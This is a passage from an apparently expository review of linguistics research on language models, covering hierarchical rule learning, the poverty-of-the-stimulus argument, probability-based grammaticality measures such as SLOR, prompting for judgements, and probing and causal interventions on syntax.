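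A second task tested whether a preference for the main-clause rule reflected a general bias towards hierarchical structure. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. In *My zebra by the yaks swam*, the verb becomes *swims* if it agrees with its subject and *swim* if it agrees with the nearest noun. The training sentences again fitted both rules.

The table gives the median result over 100 copies of each network. Every network except the tree networks processes a sentence as a sequence of words. Attention lets a network look back at all the input words while it produces its output.

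| Network | Main auxiliary moved | Verb agrees with subject |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU (a relative of the LSTM), no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM designed to favour nested phrases | 5% | 5% |
| GRU, with brackets around phrases in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, wrong phrase structure | 5% | 7% |
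| Tree network, correct phrase structure | 99% | 94% |

Two of the networks without trees usually moved the main auxiliary, but both made the verb agree with the nearest noun in the tense task, so they can't have had a general hierarchical bias. Scores on questions also ranged from 17% to 90% among copies of the simple recurrent network that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training examples.

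Despite their preferences, the plain GRU and the tree network each learned either rule perfectly when the training questions fitted only that rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require a network with syntactic structure built in. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that Transformers also strongly prefer rules based on word order, and attributed their success on grammar tests mainly to the size of their training sets.

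Both studies trained networks to turn one sentence into another, whereas language models learn by predicting the next word. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on small Transformers trained from scratch. A network trained to convert *My walrus does move* into a question learns only from its errors on the question, while a language model also learns from its errors on the statement. Across five tasks, including forming questions in English and German, only next-word prediction consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Earlier work on the same question data had found that Transformers switched to this rule well after they had learned the training examples perfectly.

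The result weakens the case for built-in trees, but only the questions are ambiguous. The statements contain other evidence of structure. In *My walrus by the yaks does read*, for example, the auxiliary agrees with *walrus*, not the nearer *yaks*. A language model has to predict *does* from the words before it, whereas a network that converts a finished statement into a question can copy the auxiliary. This may partly explain why next-word prediction helps.

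Ahuja and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of simplicity. They wrote grammars for an agreement task, some hierarchical and some that build sentences from left to right, and compared them by Bayes' rule:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second is higher for simpler grammars. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule where a hierarchical grammar had the higher score, and failed to learn it in a case where a left-to-right grammar scored higher. This is a correlation in artificial data, so it doesn't establish that networks weigh grammars this way.

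The same networks contained both rules. By removing some attention components, Ahuja and colleagues isolated one part of a trained network that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. Both parts persisted throughout training. A model that nearly always applies the right rule may therefore still contain the heuristic.

### How much text it takes to prefer structure

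A network can also acquire a bias by training on text before it starts the ambiguous task. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much text this takes. They trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa, which had learned from about 30 billion.

Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes. In one of the 20 tasks, every sentence in the first class had a main verb in the *-ing* form and contained the word *the*, while no sentence in the second class had either. The test separated the two cues with sentences such as *These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children*, which has a main verb in *-ing* but no *the*. A model that learned the rule about verbs puts this sentence in the first class, and one that learned the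 rule about *the* puts it in the second.

Nearly all the models could learn the grammatical rules when the training data were unambiguous, although those that had learned from fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. But when both cues fitted the data, all the models that had learned from a billion words or fewer mostly relied on the surface cue. Only the published RoBERTa used the grammatical cue with any regularity, and it still often used the surface one. Models learn to recognise a grammatical feature long before they tend to rely on it. This would also explain why BERT could tell subjects from objects and still fail on HANS.

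Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few of the ambiguous examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The model pretrained on a billion words mostly switched to that rule once such examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the total. Models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched.

The study included no model with between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training data, and the published RoBERTa also learned from more varied text, so the results don't show exactly how many words are needed. The number also depends on the competing cue, because the models relied heavily on capital letters but hardly at all on sentence length.

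### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Children never hear a billion words before they can speak well. Chomsky and others have argued that what children do hear is too ambiguous to explain how they learn grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning, which amounts to this:

1. The sentences children hear fit both the right rule and many wrong ones.
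2. Children reliably learn the right rule anyway.
3. A learner with only general-purpose abilities could not be relied on to choose the right rule from those sentences.
4. Therefore children have inborn biases that are specific to language.

Questions are the standard example. By one estimate, fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children distinguish the main-clause rule from the first-auxiliary rule. Critics reply that other sentences, such as those with agreement, provide indirect evidence that grammar is hierarchical. Networks have no built-in grammar, so training them on a child's input can test the third premise.

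Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, did this with 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children, leaving out what the children said. They trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict the next word, and then compared the probabilities of six questions made from one statement. For *The dog who has seen a boy did try*, the six were:

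| Auxiliary moved to the front | Auxiliary deleted | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | *Has the dog who seen a boy did try?* |
| First | Main | *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* |
| First | None | *Has the dog who has seen a boy did try?* |
| Main | First | *Did the dog who seen a boy did try?* |
| Main | Main | *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?* |
| Main | None | *Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?* |

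Only the fifth question is correct, and it was the second least common choice. The most common choice was the second question, which differs from the correct one only in its first word. To reject it, a network must detect that *has* doesn't go with *try*, even though a relative clause separates them. The fifth and sixth questions use only the hierarchical structure. Together they made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the Transformers', less than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the six.

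The networks beat a 5-gram model at predicting text and did well on many of the tests in Zorro, so they were not simply poor language models. Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, and these networks failed to learn the main-clause rule too. The researchers concluded that people must have stronger biases than these networks, or must learn from something besides strings of words.

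Yang and colleagues extended the test to four phenomena with PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children hear by the age of five, and about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. In one version of this text, they left out every sentence that gave direct evidence for the right rule. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses a similar manipulation on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese.

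The table gives accuracy after training on the version without direct evidence. It also includes GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of ordinary text, for comparison.

| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentence | 5-gram, 50 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | *Did the man who read the book will leave?* | 56.9 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 78.7 |
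| Islands | *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* | 61.4 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 95.1 |
| Reflexives | *The boy said the girl likes himself.* | 43.1 | 52.8 | 65.1 | 77.5 |
| *Wanna* | *Who do you wanna laugh?* | 74.6 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 43.6 |

The Transformers scored significantly above chance on all four phenomena, and Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that they extracted hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. This interpretation is convincing for islands and reflexives, where the Transformers clearly beat the 5-gram model, but not for questions, where the 5-gram model beat them at every size of this training text. On *wanna*, the two did equally well at 10 million words. GPT-2's low score on *wanna* probably reflects its mostly written training text, where the word is rare.

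Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate had no consistent effect. Yang and colleagues also tried giving small models a helpful bias, for example by guiding their attention with each sentence's phrase structure. This improved scores on BLiMP and other broad tests, but the gains on PoSH-Bench were smaller and less consistent.

Children improve faster. In an earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, children between about three and four and a half formed 38% of such questions correctly, and children up to a year or so older formed 80% correctly. On reflexives, children went from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six, while the Transformers reached only 73.1% after training on 100 million words. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the children produced or acted out sentences and the models only compared them.

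### What each side may conclude

Defenders of inborn grammar may conclude that no one has yet shown a general-purpose network learning the rule for questions from the amount and kind of language a child hears. Bazin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the BabyLM challenge as a whole. The first challenge included Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues' test of surface and grammatical cues. Scores range from −1, for a model that always uses the surface cue, to 1, for one that always uses the grammatical cue. The winning design scored −0.01 when trained on 10 million words and 0.10 when trained on 100 million, and most entries scored below zero.

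The comparison even favours the networks in one respect, because many of them go through their training text up to ten times. A model trained on 100 million words may process a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

These failures don't prove that children have an inborn grammar. Children also hear intonation and see what people are talking about, and they may be better than networks at applying what they learn from one construction to another. Inborn biases that aren't specific to language could also be enough to lead children to the right rule. The tree network that succeeded in 2020 is also weak evidence for an inborn grammar, because it received the correct phrase structure of every sentence. A child would first have to work that out, perhaps from intonation or meaning.

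Opponents of the argument may conclude that a learner doesn't need built-in grammar to arrive at a hierarchical rule. The Transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained learned such a rule from ambiguous questions, and RoBERTa acquired a preference for grammatical cues from text alone. This evidence is limited by the models' input, since the Transformers learned from artificial sentences and RoBERTa from far more words than any child hears. Bazin and colleagues therefore reject the claim that language models have refuted the argument, and they list Futrell and Mahowald's 2025 article among the works that make this claim. In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that language models are compatible with generative linguistics, the tradition that Chomsky founded, and are also a success for theories that derive grammar from use.

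Bazin and colleagues also argue that models must learn differently from children, because training on speech rather than Wikipedia makes little difference to their scores. The evidence that it makes little difference is mixed. On PoSH-Bench, Transformers trained on 10 to 50 million words of the mostly spoken text did much better on *wanna* than those trained on as much Wikipedia text, but somewhat worse on questions.

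The dispute about children matters less to the question of which rule a large model uses now. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine parts of PoSH-Bench, including the questions that small models failed. A model of that size was probably trained on many questions that fit only the main-clause rule. Even the networks that preferred the first auxiliary in 2020 learned the main-clause rule once their training data contained such questions.

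## Sentence probability and grammaticality

Most of the tests described so far compare probabilities, and the probability of a sentence depends on more than its grammar. Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-2 gives the grammatical *The moons emerge* a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*. People write about one moon far more often than about several, and this outweighs the agreement error.

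Word frequency and sentence length also affect probability, so researchers compare sentences in minimal pairs. But familiar wording can decide which sentence gets the higher probability even in a well-made pair. Standard Ukrainian has a special form for names in direct address, so someone calling a man named *Oleh* should say *Olezhe*. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs. On average, the models gave the standard form of address the higher probability in only 15% of the pairs that tested it, compared with 95% accuracy on subject-verb agreement.

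Length explains part of this, since the address forms are about half a token longer on average. Dividing each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens raised the score only to 32%. A model with extra training on Ukrainian text scored 95% by the same measure, so the other models' preference probably reflects their training text.

### Correcting for frequency and length

The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

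SLOR(s) = (log p_model(s) − log p_unigram(s)) / length

Here p_unigram(s) is the probability of the sentence if each word were drawn at random according to its overall frequency. Subtracting its logarithm compensates for rare words, and dividing by the number of tokens compensates for length. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Sentence | log₂ p_model | log₂ p_unigram | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
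| *The cat slept* | −15 | −24 | 3 |
| *The ocelot dozed* | −30 | −39 | 3 |
| *Cat the slept* | −27 | −24 | −1 |

The scrambled sentence has eight times the raw probability of the one about the ocelot, but SLOR gives the two grammatical sentences equal scores and the scrambled one a lower score. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average amount by which context raises the log probability of each word in a sentence. A SLOR of 3 bits means the words are typically eight times as probable in context as they are in general.

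Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced the measure in 2012. Five years later, Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin found that, of the corrections they tried, it matched people's acceptability ratings best. They were using n-gram models and simple recurrent networks, and SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced it with a formula that they could adjust to each model:

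acceptability ∝ (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

In this formula, *p* is the log probability from the model, *u* is the log probability from word frequencies, and ℓ is the length. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β and γ from people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and checked the fit on held-out sentences. They did this for Pythia and OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters.

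The adjusted formula predicted the ratings better than SLOR for every model. With the two largest Pythia models, its correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and 0.33 higher than raw log probability's. This closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and the correlation of 0.86 between two halves of the human raters.

In every model, the frequency term β came out below 1 and the length term γ above 0, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. The larger models generally needed less correction for frequency, which Tjuatja and colleagues traced to these models' better prediction of rare words in context. The name of a chemical is rare in general but not in an article about that chemical, so a model that uses the context well needs little correction for it. Most of the improvement over SLOR came from γ, and adjusting β alone helped very little.

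A fixed correction therefore makes large models look less human than they are. Other work also casts doubt on SLOR as a universal correction. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR performed badly with that paper's models, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that PenLP, which adjusts only for length, did better for later models.

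### Messages and errors

None of these formulas corrects for plausibility. Hu and colleagues deal with it through a theory of how sentences get into a body of text. A writer has a message *m* in mind, and some messages are more common than others. The writer then expresses the message grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

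P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over every *m* and *g*

The theory assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical expression, so it treats *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* as different messages. It also assumes that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε, and that they usually produce something close to the intended sentence. If there are *K* possible single errors, each has a probability of about ε/K.

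Take a minimal pair in which *s* expresses *m* correctly and *s′* contains one error. Nearly all the probability of *s* comes from writers who meant *m* and expressed it correctly, and nearly all the probability of *s′* comes from writers who meant *m* and slipped. In simplified form:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K)

Three predictions follow.

1. Both lines contain log P(m). Across many minimal pairs, the log probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should therefore rise and fall together, and do so less closely when the two sentences differ more in meaning.
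2. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error. If people's ratings also combine the plausibility of the message with the seriousness of the error, the same subtraction removes plausibility from the ratings. The difference in log probability within a pair should then correlate with the difference in ratings.
3. When the sentences are not paired, the messages don't cancel. A grammatical sentence with message *m₁* is more probable than an ungrammatical one with message *m₂* only if log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) > log(ε/K). Probability may therefore separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

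If ε is 1/100 and *K* is 10, an ungrammatical sentence is more probable than a grammatical one whenever its message is more than about 1,000 times as probable as the other's. Differences of that size are common. For example, a model may well assign a higher probability to *He went to the store herself* than to *Cordelia went to the store herself*, because few sentences are about anyone called Cordelia.

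Hu and colleagues tested the predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for English, and a small GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for Chinese. As predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning.

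To test the second prediction, they used ratings of English sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and of Chinese sentences from a syntax textbook. Differences in log probability correlated with differences in ratings in both languages. The correlation was weaker for English pairs that matched less well in meaning, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear sign of this.

They tested the third prediction only in English, by pooling all the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUCs for raw probability, SLOR and three other scores were at most 0.75, although the same models were correct on about 80% of minimal pairs.

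The correlation within pairs only weakly supports the theory, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities under almost any model, including an n-gram model. The poor separation matters more, because critics had cited it against language models. Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued in 2024 that if probability revealed grammaticality, some threshold would divide the good sentences from the bad. According to the theory, even a model with perfect knowledge of the grammar would have no such threshold. Length alone rules one out, because a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and most are so long that they are less probable than any given short error.

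The theory suggests another reason why neural models did worse on the LI-Adger pairs than on BLiMP. Some of the pairs researchers made from *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences hardly match in meaning. One contains a grammatical sentence about apples falling to a lower deck and the ungrammatical *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*, so a model's preference between them is weak evidence about its grammar.

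### Whether ungrammaticality has its own surprisal signature

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, argue that minimal-pair tests find a link between surprisal and grammar because grammar is the only thing the tests vary. They compare this to inferring from a diner's look of disgust that a dish has too much salt. The inference works if salt is the only thing that can go wrong, but too much oregano can cause the same look.

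They therefore wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as *John was craving a glass of cold water*, and four altered versions of each sentence that went wrong in different ways. They measured how much each change raised surprisal in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. If surprisal tracked grammar, they reasoned, it should rise most for the ungrammatical version.

| Ending | What changes | Predicted rise | Result compared with *water cold* |
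|---|---|---|---|
| *cold beer* | A less common phrase | Smallest | Lower in all eight models |
| *cold tears* | Odd, but possible | Low | No significant difference in seven models, higher in one |
| *cold laptops* | Makes no sense | Medium | Higher in all eight models |
| *water cold* | Ungrammatical | Largest | |

The models distinguished flawed sentences from acceptable ones, but nonsensical endings raised surprisal more than ungrammatical ones did, by 2.3 to 4.7 units depending on the model. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probabilities are not a reliable proxy for grammaticality.

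They are right that a high surprisal doesn't reveal what is wrong with a sentence, and the theory of messages and errors predicts this too. *A glass of cold laptops* expresses a very improbable message correctly, while *a glass of water cold* expresses a common message with one error. Under the theory, the error need not raise surprisal more than the absurd message does.

The experiment therefore weakens the case for minimal pairs less than its title suggests. A researcher who uses a minimal pair already knows which sentence is ungrammatical. The researcher varies one factor at a time, as controlled experiments normally do, keeping the message nearly constant to see whether the model's probabilities respond to the error. Leivada and colleagues' objection would defeat an attempt to find the ungrammatical sentences in unlabelled text by looking for high surprisal.

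A simple heuristic could still explain a model's response to an error. Every ungrammatical sentence in this experiment reversed the last two words, and an n-gram model could assign a higher probability to *cold water* than to *water cold* because the first sequence appeared more often in its training data. The results show only that the models are sensitive to word order within a short phrase.

### Reading grammaticality from activations

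Even if a model's output probabilities mix grammar with meaning, the model might still keep the two apart internally. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the originals from the damaged copies using a model's activations at the end of each sentence. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions.

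The probe was then tested on kinds of sentences absent from its training data. For the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, its AUC on BLiMP was 0.76, compared with about 0.61 for log probability averaged over the sentence's tokens. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, the AUCs were about 0.82 and 0.69. The probe also did better than probability on BLiMP's minimal pairs, scoring about 84% against 78%. In all six models, it did better than probability on negative polarity items but worse on ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can fill in.

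To test whether the probe was detecting implausibility rather than ungrammaticality, Wang and colleagues ran it on pairs of grammatical sentences such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. It did considerably worse than probability on these pairs, and its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with log probability (0.09 to 0.47). Leivada and colleagues could not find this distinction between ungrammaticality and implausibility in surprisal.

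The probe was trained only on English, but it also worked to some extent on six other languages. The table gives the AUC of log probability and of the probe for the larger Llama and Gemma models in the study.

| Language | Llama 3.1, 8 billion: probability | Probe | Gemma 2, 9 billion: probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
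| Italian | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Some of these gains are small, and on Dutch minimal pairs, where the message stays nearly constant, probability beat the probe in every model tested. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because English makes up so much of the models' training text.

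Li and Kim used stricter controls, with probes fitted to sentences from BLiMP and a similar benchmark. In one experiment, they fitted a probe to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that tracked only probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models, and in some it rose.

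Li and Kim also tested the probes on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that all violate the usual restrictions on what a verb can combine with. A probe that detected anything odd would have failed to separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, but average accuracy was only about one point lower than on plausible sentences. In another control, they calculated the directions in the activations that correspond to properties such as plausibility and truth, and removed them from the grammaticality direction. The probes worked almost as well as before. When they instead removed the average direction of other grammatical contrasts, the probes stopped working, so the method could destroy the signal.

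In BLiMP sentences where one word reveals the error, the probes also detected a difference between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions at that word, but not immediately before it.

The probes fitted on English transferred to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In the two Llama models they did almost as well as probes fitted on the language itself, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they did much worse. Even without transfer, accuracy on single sentences averaged only 67% in English and 61% in the other languages for the five models with the strongest signals, where guessing would score 50%. These activations therefore contain information about grammaticality, but a simple probe recovers it imperfectly.

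### Asking the model directly

The most obvious test is to ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists ask people. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models such questions and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Average accuracy can obscure this bias, because a system that always answers "yes" is right about every grammatical sentence and wrong about every ungrammatical one.

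Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy replied to the general approach the same year in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They compared models' answers with their probabilities and found that the answers showed less linguistic knowledge than the probabilities did. In 2024 Hu, Levy, Kyle Mahowald, Gary Lupyan and others answered Dentella and colleagues by comparing probabilities within minimal pairs, and found that models' preferences aligned with human judgements.

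Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this held people and models to different standards, since the people had judged sentences one at a time while the models only had to prefer one of a pair. Hu and colleagues answer in their 2025 article that a fair test has to suit the system it tests. A model that had never encountered the word *grammatical* in training could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

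This is a good defence of models trained only to predict text, but a weaker one for chat models, which have seen the word many times and have been trained to answer questions. But chat models also do better when asked. Lupyan reports that ChatGPT with GPT-4 beat people at judging grammaticality by the standard norms. In preliminary tests, he and a colleague found that the ability to separate grammar from meaning on request appears after further training on even a small set of instructions that contains no grammaticality judgements. So little training is unlikely to teach a model much grammar, and probably teaches it to express the grammatical knowledge it already has.

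Asking a model to choose between two sentences removes the yes-bias but allows a bias toward one position. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked their 19 models which of two sentences, labelled A and B, was standard Ukrainian, and then asked again with the order reversed. Ten models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of pairs, so their choice depended almost entirely on position. One of the ten had 12 billion parameters but no instruction training. An instruction-trained model with 4 billion parameters chose the same sentence both times in about two thirds of pairs.

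Accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem. The model with the third-highest accuracy chose the same sentence in both orders for fewer than one pair in five. Babarytskyi and colleagues scored each pair by averaging the model's preference over the two orders, which largely cancels a constant bias towards one letter and can leave a slight lean towards the right sentence. Someone who asked the model only once would have got an answer that depended mostly on the order.

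The models' average scores were lower when they were asked questions than when they were scored by probability on five of the six kinds of Ukrainian pair, including subject-verb agreement (84% versus 95%). The exception was the form of address, on which the models scored 33% when asked and 15% by probability, both below chance. Asking may have given the higher score here because the question is explicitly about the standard language, whereas a probability reflects how people write.

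## Evidence from inside the model

The first-noun rule and the subject rule give the same verb in all four versions of *The athletes near the bike know the way*, so scores on those sentences can't show which rule a model follows. Conflict items help, but a researcher has to think of a rival rule before writing the sentences that test for it.

Rules that always give the same answer can still reach it by different steps. A network using the first-noun rule needs to keep only the first noun's number, while one using the subject rule has to work out which noun heads the subject and keep that noun's number. Researchers can look for these steps with probes and test them with causal interventions.

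### Probing step by step

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), an early study of subject number, probed the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on nonce sentences.

1. They ran the network on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and recorded its activations at every word.
2. They labelled each set of activations "singular" or "plural", according to the number of the sentence's main verb.
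3. They trained a probe to predict the label from the activations.
4. They tested the probe on new sentences, scoring those on which the LSTM chose the right verb form separately from those on which it chose the wrong one.

In the most informative part of the network, the probe was right 91% of the time on sentences the LSTM got right and 65% of the time on those it got wrong. Probes trained on single positions showed that, in the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the subject's grammatical number was already harder to decode at the subject itself, before any attractor had appeared. Testing only the final verb would have made the attractor seem to be the sole cause of the errors.

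A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Suppose it has to label parts of speech. It could memorise that the activations for *walk* go with "verb", as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, and learn nothing about the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the text accordingly and trains a second probe on it. Since the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

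selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

If one hypothetical probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and another scores 95% and 70%, the second gives better evidence about the model despite being less accurate. It is more selective, meaning that the gap between its two scores is larger. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as more complex ones, and more selective. When selectivity is low, we can't tell where the probe's success came from, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The model may still have the information.

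Even a selective probe, including the grammaticality probes in the previous section, leaves open whether the model uses the information.

### Do syntax probes predict grammar scores?

If probes measured the syntactic knowledge that models rely on, models with better probe scores should do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

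Their probes recover a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, the tree links *keys* to *rattle* and *cabinet* to *keys*, so *cabinet* and *rattle* are neighbours in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. The structural probe learns to transform the activations so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them. Its score is the share of the tree's links it recovers. A second version constrains the transformation differently, and a head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on.

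Agarwal and colleagues also needed to allow for the general quality of a model's activations, which could improve both probe scores and grammar scores. They therefore trained a control probe on a task without syntax, estimating how similar two words of the same part of speech are according to GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed set of numbers whatever its context. They then fitted a regression across the 32 models:

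BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | β₁ | *p* | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, second version | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control (word similarity) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the differences between models that the probe score accounts for. The best syntax probe therefore accounted for about 5% of them, and the control probe for nearly as much.

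When Agarwal and colleagues analyzed each grammatical phenomenon separately, they found a significant relationship only for anaphor agreement (*themselves* or *herself*), and only with the two structural probes. They distrust even this result, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms (*p* = 0.009), although its task is unrelated to verb forms.

They also took four difficult sets of pairs on agreement and filler-gap dependencies, and checked whether the structural probe found the one link that should decide each pair, such as the link from subject to verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60% of pairs for most models. Unrelated results would match about as often. For example, if the probe were right on 60% of pairs and the model on 80%, they would match on 56% by chance.

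This is a good reason not to rank models by probe scores, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside any one model. Thirty-two models are few for detecting a modest relationship, and a model could use the link between subject and verb without storing it as a linguist's tree. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, so they didn't test whether the models used the trees. They conclude that tests of behaviour remain the gold standard. That is fair for measuring how well a model handles grammar, but those tests can't show how it does so.

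### Removing information

The crudest causal test is to delete a piece of information and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from BERT's final activations, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

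| Property | Guessing | Probe | Words right, intact | Words right, property deleted | Words right, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 11.4% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
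| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues deleted that information. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy didn't correlate with how much deleting the property hurt BERT's predictions. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in these tests. When they hid the word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while random deletion lowered it by 0.4, so the information may have helped a little.

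The large losses at the top of the table are harder to interpret. Deleting the dependency types removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at each word, leaving only 30 for any purpose. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of them. They then tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the others. Deleting the 41 directions for dependency types lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0%.

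BERT therefore uses information about dependencies to predict words, but losing it lowers accuracy by closer to 15 points than 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries. But the older method's fault is that it deletes too much, which can't explain why deleting phrase boundaries did no harm.

### Swapping the subject's number

Swapping replaces one value with another that the model produces, so it causes less unintended disruption. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used swaps to study agreement in five sizes of GPT-2 and in two other Transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet.

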